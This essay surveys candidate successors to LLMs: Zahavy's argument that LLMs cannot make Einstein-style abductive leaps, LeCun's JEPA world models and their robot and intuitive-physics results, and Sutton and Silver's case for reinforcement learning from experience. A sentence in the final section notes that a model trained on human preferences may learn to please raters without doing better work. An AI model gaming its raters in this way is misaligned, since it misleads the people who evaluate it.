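Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, asks whether an LLM that knew what Albert Einstein knew could have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity. His answer is no, and he explains it with a distinction that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between three kinds of inference. Suppose it rained last night, rain wets the street, and the street is wet this morning:

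- Deduction goes from the rule and the rain to the wet street. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion.
- Induction goes from many rainy nights and wet mornings to the rule.
- Abduction goes from the wet street to an explanation of it, such as rain or a burst pipe. The explanation may be wrong, and sometimes it is one that nobody has thought of before.

Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He grants that a current model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might also have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but abandoned them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging.

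The assumptions themselves didn't come from the data, because Newton's theory agreed with almost everything anyone could measure. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity makes all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a machine trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce. It would have had no reason to rethink space and time, and might well have accepted Vulcan as the explanation for Mercury's drift.

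Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof and realised that the person would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they were falling. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. Zahavy believes that Einstein took this step by simulating a bodily experience, which an LLM has never had, and calls LLMs "structurally incapable" of it. He proposes a model of the physical world in which an AI can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

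Zahavy's argument from prediction error has a gap. Prediction errors shape an LLM's weights during training, but the finished model doesn't work on those errors when someone gives it a problem. Einstein's brain wasn't trained to reduce errors in planetary orbits either. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly across empty space, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. Zahavy thinks an AI could plausibly find such contradictions by searching the scientific literature. He denies only that it could come up with the right new principle to resolve them.

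The claim that this requires a body rests largely on one physicist's description of his own thinking. It is hard to know how far to generalise from that description, or how much physical sensation contributed to his thinking. The falling man takes only a sentence to describe, and LLMs have been trained on many descriptions of falling, but that doesn't show that an LLM would have been the first to think of him.

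According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that LLMs can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing among known diseases to explain a patient's symptoms. He also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles test the explanatory half of Einstein's leap, and the best models now solve nearly all of the original set. By his own standard, then, LLMs already have much of the ability needed for such a leap, but they lack the imagined experience that raises the question.

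But models seem to struggle with explanation in less familiar settings. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, gave models a formal system, such as a simple language for describing computations, and a second version whose rules might have been altered. The models often noticed a change but had trouble identifying which rules were responsible. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. More reasoning helped only a little, though the researchers call that result preliminary.

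The mathematics that OpenAI published in 2026 mostly doesn't answer Zahavy's argument, though it appears to. In his scheme, proving someone else's conjecture from accepted axioms is deduction, and he had already predicted that LLMs would become good at it. He also limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. Still, a hard proof can require inventing an intermediate idea that makes the rest possible, so the line between deduction and invention is less clear than his scheme suggests.

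Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Even hundreds of new proofs might not change that judgement. An LLM would have to produce a new definition or theory that mathematicians adopt because it helps them with their own problems, and it usually takes years to see whether they will.

If Zahavy is right that the missing ingredient is physical experience, his argument applies only partly to multimodal systems. He thinks a model that passively watches video learns which images tend to follow which, and so still lacks the experience Einstein had. The objection might not apply to a system that learned by acting in a realistic simulation, even if it also contained a language model. For text-only models, one could try the experiment he imagines, which is to train an LLM on nothing written after 1907, give it unlimited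 time to reason about gravity, and see whether it comes up with Einstein's thought experiment about a person falling from a roof.

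## Could models that learn to predict the physical world be the successor?

LeCun's alternative to the LLM is a predictive world model, which would let a robot work out what a push would do to a mug before pushing it. He set out his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His start-up, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), now develops it. Other companies build world models that represent the future as video or a three-dimensional scene, an approach LeCun considers a mistake.

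### Predicting a summary

Suppose a camera films a mug on a table, with a tree moving in the wind behind it. A network that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel would have to place every leaf, which nobody can do. A JEPA predicts only a summary of the next frame, and the summary can omit the leaves.

The design has two networks. The encoder turns a frame into a summary, which is a list of numbers. The predictor takes the summary of the current frame, together with an action, and estimates the summary of the frame that follows. If *x* is the current frame, *y* the next one and *a* the action, then

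*u* = Enc(*x*) and *v* = Enc(*y*)

*v̂* = Pred(*u*, *a*)

loss = ‖*v̂* − *v*‖²

The last line adds up the squared differences between the predicted summary and the real one. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this total, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps prediction, such as the mug's position, and drop what is unpredictable. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a small JEPA whose encoder reduces each frame to 192 numbers. When they trained a separate network to turn those numbers back into a picture, it recovered the general scene but lost finer details such as the angle of a robot's gripper.

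The target *y* can be something other than the next frame. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid patches of videos and trained a model to predict summaries of the hidden parts from the visible parts. This stage of training needs no record of anyone's actions, so they could use more than a million hours of internet video.

### How the training can collapse

A JEPA can reach zero loss without learning anything. If the encoder gives every frame the same summary, say a list of sevens, the predictor can always answer with sevens and be right. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen because the encoder produces the target that the predictor has to match. LLMs don't have this problem because the text fixes the right answer in advance, so a language model can't make "fever" easier to predict by changing what counts as "fever".

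One remedy is to take an encoder trained elsewhere and freeze it. Collapse is then impossible, but the world model can use only what that encoder already picks out. In its first stage, V-JEPA 2 instead produces the targets with a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the original's. Training treats these targets as fixed, so the encoder can't reduce the loss directly by making them easier to predict. The constant solution still exists, though, and Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have only a limited understanding of why training avoids it.

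*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaces this trick with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the summaries to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud of equal width in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks random directions, measures how far each summary lies along each one, and checks whether those measurements form a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if every such one-dimensional view matches, the whole cloud matches. In *LeWorldModel*, which uses 1,024 directions, the full training objective is

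total loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × SIGReg

A list of sevens for every frame would look like a single spike from every direction, so the penalty would be severe. *LeJEPA* also proves that this bell-shaped cloud minimises the worst-case error on later tasks, and reports tests on models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

SIGReg doesn't rule out every useless solution. In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues at AMI Labs and several universities trained a model on clips of robot arms in many different rooms. The rooms varied enough between clips to fill out the bell-shaped cloud, and each room was trivial to predict because it stayed the same throughout its clip. The encoder's summaries captured the room but not the robot, and plans based on them scored zero. The researchers fixed this by also training a small network to work out from two consecutive summaries which action the robot had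 taken between them, which it can't do if the summaries leave out the robot.

### Planning with a world model

A trained world model only predicts, so a separate planning procedure has to choose actions. V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm like this:

1. The encoder summarises the current camera image and a photograph of the goal.
2. The software draws hundreds of random action sequences, and the predictor estimates the summary that each would lead to.
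3. The software scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted end state and the goal. It keeps the best, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats this several times.
4. The arm carries out the first action of the winning sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

If *T* is the number of actions in a sequence and *g* is the goal's summary, the planner looks for the sequence that minimises

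cost = ‖*v̂*(after *T* actions) − *g*‖

Nobody has to program the arm for a particular task or reward it for success. A new photograph gives it a new job.

To look several steps ahead, the predictor must work from its own earlier predictions, so its errors build up. LeCun himself makes a similar complaint about LLMs, and both Assran and colleagues and Maes and colleagues list the problem as a limit of their systems. Taking a new picture after every action helps a great deal because the next plan starts from what really happened. But it can't repair a long plan whose later steps were wrong from the beginning, and long plans matter most for ambitious goals.

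### Robot arms and 62 hours of data

For the robot tests, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video. The video showed people operating a robot arm by remote control, including failed attempts. They then tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that learns to copy demonstrations. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the full dataset from which they had taken their own video.

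| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 got this far in unfamiliar rooms with so little robot data, which is the best evidence that watching video teaches a system something useful for physical work. Its success rates are rough, though. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the results must depend heavily on chance or on how the researchers set up each test. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

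The tasks were short, and people did much of the planning. Picking up and placing an object took 18 actions, none of which moved the gripper more than about 13 centimetres. The researchers supplied a photograph of the arm gripping the object as the goal for the first four actions, one of the object near its destination for the next ten, and one of the finished job for the last four. The robot had to work out how to reach each stage, but not that an object must be gripped before it can be moved.

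Each action also took 16 seconds to choose, or nearly five minutes for the whole job. Later designs are much faster. Maes and colleagues' model has only 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor and finishes a plan in under a second. But they tested it on simpler, simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, and they too describe short planning horizons as a limit.

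### Spotting impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and timing how long they stare. Researchers can run a similar test on a JEPA by measuring the distance between the summary it predicts and the summary of what the video shows. They call this distance "surprise", and it should be larger when the video shows something impossible.

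*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the original V-JEPA on pairs of videos that were the same except that one showed an impossible event. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, 66% on a second test and 62% on a third. Guessing would give 50%. Two multimodal LLMs, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, and a model that predicts pixels all scored close to chance. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on about a week of video did better than chance.

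The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers read V-JEPA's answer directly from its prediction error, while the LLMs had to look at both videos and write which one was impossible. An LLM might represent the impossible event internally and still fail to report it. V-JEPA detected vanishing objects well, but on some tests it was not significantly better than an untrained network at detecting impossible collisions, objects passing through each other or objects changing colour.

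One weakness of predicting summaries is that they can leave out details such as colour. In *LeWorldModel*, an object that jumped to a new place produced a clear rise in surprise in all three simulated settings, while an object that abruptly changed colour produced a smaller rise that could have been chance. Ignoring colour does no harm when the task is to push a block, but a driving system that ignored it would miss a red light. The encoder has no advance information about which details a later task will need.

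V-JEPA's large lead also mostly disappeared on harder videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses photorealistic scenes with moving cameras and objects that go out of sight for longer. Each scene comes as four videos, arranged so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way. A model therefore can't do well just by learning that certain movements look odd.

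| Test | V-JEPA 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys (original) | 87.2% | 56.4% | not given |
| IntPhys 2, easy scenes | 54.0% | 64.4% | 96.2% |
| IntPhys 2, hard scenes | 59.4% | 54.5% | 95.5% |
| IntPhys 2, all main scenes | 57.5% | 55.6% | 96.4% |
| IntPhys 2, held-out scenes | 56.4% | 56.1% | 92.4% |

Most of the model scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so if anything they overstate the models' ability. The older V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original test, so training V-JEPA 2 on much more video didn't make it better at this. As of mid-2025, then, neither kind of system was close to matching people at following objects through a realistic scene. Developers have since replaced the LLMs in both studies with stronger ones, so these scores are poor evidence of how the two approaches compare now.

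### Plans within plans

Long tasks are hard for a planner because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ten options at each of 18 steps give 10¹⁸ sequences, and a real robot arm has far more than ten options. People deal with this by planning in layers. Someone flying to Seoul thinks first about reaching the airport and only later about which foot to put on the stairs.

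Zhang and colleagues built such layers into a JEPA. The lowest level predicts the near future in detail, and each higher level predicts further ahead with its own summary. The top level finds a rough route to the goal. The first predicted state on that route becomes the target for the level below, which plans towards it in finer steps. This repeats down to the lowest level, which produces the movements. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up that aims to reduce the computation the search needs, describes a four-level version in which one prediction covers 5 time steps at the bottom and 40 at the top.

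The clearest gain came in a simulated maze that a four-legged robot, the "ant", has to cross using camera images. A single-level model succeeded 18% of the time. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, with less computation for planning, though a fourth level lowered it to 63%. The higher levels learned, without explicit instruction, to keep the ant's position and drop the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

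The researchers also examined why the layers helped. In the lowest-level summaries of a three-level model, nearly every distant place in the maze was about equally far from the goal, so a planner using them couldn't measure its progress. In the higher-level summaries, distances fell steadily along the corridors. But when the researchers kept a single-level planner and changed only its distance measure to use these better summaries, the three-level model still scored just 22%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on breaking the route into stages. Better summaries also mattered, because a rival design that plans in stages but uses the same summary at every level did only about half as well in the maze.

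The advantage didn't appear on the block-pushing task, where three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to teach the upper level much. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared the path the model proposed with the path a human operator had taken in a recording. The layered model came closer to the operator's path than the single-level one, but they didn't run the plans on a physical arm, which they name as a next step.

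### Rendering the world in full

Generative world models produce visual predictions of the future. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs makes Marble, which builds a 3D scene from a few images. Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive environments that a player or software agent can move around in, and Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, takes a starting scene and a written description of an action and produces a video of what might happen next, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

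LeCun objects that such models waste effort on details nobody can predict. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, give the examples of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree. The simplest kind of pixel prediction also turns uncertain details into a blur. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), guessing 0.5 minimises the average squared error, so the network predicts grey. Modern video generators avoid this by drawing one possible future instead of the average of them all, but they still have to use computing power to draw every leaf.

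In the robot tests, Assran and colleagues adapted a version of Cosmos to plan for one of their arms. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. With Cosmos, the arm reached a given point in 80% of trials but never managed to pick up and place anything. The team believed this was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. Its developers might have got better results, so the speed difference is more convincing than the success rates.

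The physics tests support LeCun's argument less well. A Cosmos model scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys, almost level with V-JEPA 2, although both scored near chance or not far above it on IntPhys 2. Cosmos predicts in a compressed space before it generates the picture, and PAN 2 also predicts an internal representation first. The disagreement is therefore over whether the representation should have to contain enough information to redraw the scene, rather than over whether to predict pixels or summaries. According to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative models.

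Drawing the scene also lets people see where a prediction went wrong, and lets developers train other systems, including robots, in a generated world. A JEPA may well be the better planner for a robot arm and a generative model the better simulator, in which case neither has to replace the other.

### What no world model has done

No JEPA has yet carried out a long physical task from a single distant goal, or reasoned about an open-ended problem. None has written a working program, proved a theorem or learned a fact it needed by asking someone. Generative world models can produce impressive scenes, but generating a scene is different from deciding what to do in it. Both kinds of model are far behind LLMs as candidates for AGI, except in physical prediction and control, where their abilities are still modest.

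Specifying goals is an underrated part of the problem. V-JEPA 2's arm needs a photograph of the finished job, which is easy to supply for a cup on a shelf but impossible for a profitable company or a correct proof. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting their model to language so that people can state goals in words, as do Zhang and colleagues. Assran and colleagues did connect V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos well for its size, but the language model supplied the words. An AI that could set up a business would need to represent contracts and customers, and no published result shows that it would learn to do this by predicting video.

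LeCun's supporters can fairly reply that these systems are young and small. V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion weights, against the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, and few people who saw GPT-2's rambling output in 2019 would have guessed what later GPT models could do. But those models improved steadily and visibly as developers made them larger. In *V-JEPA 2*, increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised the average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point, and tripling the size of the encoder added another 1.5. Those scores were already well above 80%, so they had limited room to rise, and recognition tests don't measure planning. Still, nobody has published results showing that these systems improve with scale in the long, smooth way that persuaded investors to pay for GPT-4.

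The comparison with children also supports world models less than LeCun's argument suggests. V-JEPA 2 learned from over 60 times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in his example has been awake, and still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. A child has the great advantage of being able to touch things and see what happens, which suggests that world models may need experience of acting, not just more video.

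### Money and interests

Investors are putting money into the idea. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in one funding round. On 28 September 2026, the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's startup, for about $8.2 billion in shares. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that the sale closed on 13 November, when the shares were worth about $8.0 billion. Li became AMD's chief scientist. AMD said that knowing how the most advanced models are changing would help it plan its products, which is a sensible reason to buy such a company whether or not world models lead to AGI.

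LeCun now has a commercial stake in his thesis. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs, which would benefit if LLMs failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have an even larger stake in the opposite view. These interests don't make either side wrong, but it matters who ran the experiments. LeCun is an author of V-JEPA 2, *LeJEPA*, *LeWorldModel*, *H-JEPA* and the first of the two physics studies, so most of the favourable evidence comes from people who work with him. But several of the same researchers also published IntPhys 2, a test on which their own model did little better than guessing.

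## Could systems that learn from their own experience be the successor?

Richard Sutton and David Silver believe that intelligence comes from acting and learning from the results over a lifetime, and that copying human text is no substitute. Sutton received the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

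In lecture slides on the history of AI, Sutton writes that "to know is to predict experience". By this definition, someone who knows that a cup is full can predict how heavy it will feel and what will happen if they tip it. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict what people write about cups, and what happens to an actual cup never corrects its predictions. LeCun makes a similar complaint, but his world models learn largely by watching. Sutton and Silver want a system that learns from the results of its own actions, with a reward that marks some results as better than others.

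### How a reward changes earlier choices

In a long game the reward comes only at the end, so the learner has to work out which earlier moves deserved it. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, does this by keeping an estimate *V*(*s*) of how good each situation *s* is. After one step, the learner receives a reward *r* (usually zero), finds itself in a new situation *s*′, and updates its estimate:

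*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the learner now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, can make distant rewards count for less.

Suppose that in some game position A always leads to position B, and B always leads to a win worth 1. If α is 0.1, γ is 1 and both estimates start at 0.5, they change like this:

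| | *V*(A) | *V*(B) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After game 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| After game 2 | 0.505 | 0.595 |
| After game 3 | 0.514 | 0.636 |

The first win raises only the estimate for B. The estimate for A starts to rise in the second game, because A leads to B, which now has a higher estimate. Over many games both estimates approach 1, and a player that prefers high-valued positions will move towards A, although nobody labelled A as good. A program that learned this way was playing backgammon at master level by 1994.

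Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many to store in a table like this, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Training adjusts the network's weights.

### Learning to play without human games

AlphaGo learned first from the games of strong human players and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, according to *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. In its second game against Lee, it played the now-famous Move 37, which professional commentators took for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

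Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It began with random moves, and after three days of playing itself it beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, as another Vietnamese article, Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, recounts. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook the best chess programs after four hours of training, though thousands of specialised chips were playing games in parallel in that time.

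AlphaZero learns in a loop:

1. A network looks at a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and settles on better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until one side wins or they draw.
4. Training adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search's choices and with the final result.

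A better network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the training penalty for a position is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

where *z* is the game's actual result, *v* is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of its attention that the search gave to each move, and *p* is the probability the network gave to that move. The second part is essentially the penalty used to pretrain an LLM. An LLM has to match the next word a person wrote, whereas AlphaZero has to match the conclusion of its own search, which keeps improving.

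DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random moves. Only the learning method carried over from Go to chess, so Znews is wrong to say that AlphaZero transferred what it had learned. AlphaZero is therefore not general in the way an LLM is.

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game to work out where each move would lead. MuZero, which followed, learned to predict this itself. It turns a position into an internal summary and predicts how a move will change that summary, much as LeCun's design does. But MuZero trains its summaries to predict rewards, good moves and who will win. Giving every position the same summary would fail, because one summary can't predict both a win and a loss. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and also learned to play Atari video games.

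### Why games were easy

These programs show that a machine can surpass people without copying them, but they had advantages that are rare elsewhere. The rules of chess are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The result of each game is unambiguous. Practice is fast, and losing a game does no damage.

Self-play also supplies an opponent as strong as the system itself. Two random players will eventually produce a winner, so AlphaZero received useful rewards from the beginning. Its opponent then improved whenever it did. A program that tried to prove theorems by typing random symbols might never succeed, in which case it would have nothing to learn from.

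Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They say this is why the field turned to human data, which gave LLMs their breadth. DeepMind itself used human data for more complicated games. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating human players.

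### The era of experience

Despite that history, Silver and Sutton think the field gave up too much when it turned to human data. In their view, an LLM that learns only from people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't become superhuman across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the data yet. Human preferences limit it too. If a rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, the model can't learn a strategy the rater fails to appreciate, as the commentators failed to appreciate Move 37.

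They expect future agents to differ from the LLMs of early 2025 in four ways. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation. It would act on the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text. Its rewards would come from the effects of its actions. And it would learn its own ways of thinking, perhaps without human language, and check them against reality. For example, a health assistant might track someone's sleep and heart rate for months, predict whether suggesting a gym or a podcast would help more, and correct its predictions based on the results.

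Streams that long are hard to learn from. If γ is 0.99 in the update above, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of its value, so the agent effectively ignores it. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that to 0.37, but many earlier actions could have led to the reward, and the agent needs far more experience to work out which ones did.

Sutton's own design for such an agent, OaK ("options and knowledge"), is meant to shorten these chains. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the door. The agent would pick out features of its experience, set itself the subtask of bringing each one about, learn an option that does so, and learn to predict where that option leads. It could then plan a journey as a few options instead of thousands of small movements. Zhang and colleagues' layered JEPA planner also breaks up long tasks, but its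 designers fixed the number of levels, whereas an OaK agent would keep inventing subtasks as long as it ran. OaK is still a research plan. It depends on neural networks that can keep learning for years without getting worse at learning, which nobody has yet shown how to build reliably.

Silver and Sutton argue that an AI can't correct inherited mistakes without contact with the world. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Getting from there to modern physics took hypotheses and experiments. General relativity is a difficult case for their argument because, by Zahavy's account, Einstein had almost no failed predictions to work from and relied on a thought experiment. Their argument is strongest against a system that only reads. An LLM agent that can run experiments does have contact with the world, though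 it may retain little of what it learns from the results.

### Silver's company

Silver left Google DeepMind to build a system of this kind. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in Europe's largest-ever seed round (a start-up's first major funding). *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that it had then hired six people whom it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company has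 not announced any results.

The company's plan is more radical than the 2025 paper. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that will discover everything from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs for itself, with no pretraining. But the 2025 paper's best recent example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, and achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also point to LLM agents that run code or operate a computer as early signs of the new era. They accept that an agent can learn from experience within its context, without changing its weights.

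Without pretraining, a system would find it much harder to get its first success. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts. Silver's superlearner would presumably start with easier things, as infants do, and find them through something like curiosity. That may work for learning to move an arm, but it is much less clear how it would lead to contract law, which people invented and mostly keep in documents.

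### LLMs already learn by trial and error

The obvious reply to Sutton and Silver is that developers already train LLMs by reinforcement learning. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RL with verifiable rewards the dominant way to turn an LLM into a reasoning model. In the most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at a problem and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above it, so training makes its tokens more likely, and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so its tokens become less likely. (The usual version also rescales these differences.)

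If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL can therefore strengthen only what the model already does sometimes, which is why many researchers suspect that it brings out abilities from pretraining and adds no new ones.

They test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

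pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Before RL, a model might solve problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it might solve A in 60% of attempts but no longer try the unusual approach that worked on B.

| | Base model, pass@1 | After RL, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | After RL, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 60% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92.4% | 0% |
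| Average | 1.5% | 30% | 95.9% | 50% |

RL has made the model twenty times as likely to be right on its first attempt, but has halved the number of problems it can solve at all. Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern in April 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that RL often improved first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) but did not extend the range of problems the base model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it.

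A month later, Nvidia researchers reached the opposite conclusion in a study called ProRL. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model never solved, no matter how many attempts it got. The curriculum study also argues that RL can go beyond the base model if training prepares the model for problems on which it would otherwise earn no reward.

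Pass@*k* can overstate a base model's ability. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone with no mathematical ability who guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting the right answer at least once. High scores at very large *k* are therefore weak evidence of hidden skill unless researchers also check the reasoning.

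RL may enable a model to do things it could not do in practice before, even when the base model already had every necessary skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by making the model more reliable at subtasks it can already solve, so that it can complete chains of them that it previously could not. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, and would need about 117,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem in about 35% of its attempts.

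Whether that ability was "already there" is partly a matter of definition. Even random typing has a tiny chance of producing any proof, so a nonzero chance of success is not enough to show ability. Under a limit of a few hundred attempts, the claim that RL mostly sharpens existing ability fits much of the evidence on standard training, with ProRL the best-known exception. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared several explanations by intervening on the base version of one reasoning model as it attempted hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". Such decisions would change little of the text but could easily determine whether a solution works.

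Sutton and Silver could accept any of these results. They never denied that RL improves LLMs, and if short practice on problems with known answers mostly sharpens old skills, they can say that LLMs need richer and longer experience. But the same results count against dropping pretraining, because pretraining gives an LLM its first successes on hard problems. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* points out that rewards are especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Every subject and style of reasoning would be new to a system that started without pretraining.

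### Where the rewards would come from

RL works best where a computer can mark the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simulator scores and the automatic checks that developers use for mathematics and code. Most valuable work has no automatic check of this kind. Developers can train on human preferences instead, but this brings back the limit Sutton and Silver complain about, and a model may learn to please the raters without doing better work.

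Silver and Sutton answer that the world provides many signals a system could learn from, including profit, exam results, error rates, energy use and whether someone enjoyed a cake. They suggest using a second network to choose and combine these signals to suit what the user wants. If someone asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the person is later unhappy with the results, that feedback changes the combination. This is better than asking an expert to judge the system's advice in advance, because it measures the advice's effects.

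Learning from a user's feedback works only if the user can tell whether the results are good. An exam can show whether someone's Spanish has improved, but a patient may feel better on a treatment that is harming them. Many results also arrive too late and too rarely. AlphaProof practised on 100 million proofs, while an AI that learned to run companies from their profits after five years would have to wait five years for each batch of results, and couldn't found anywhere near 100 million companies. Practice in a simulated economy would be faster, but the AI would learn what succeeds in the simulation, even where the simulation differs from the real economy.

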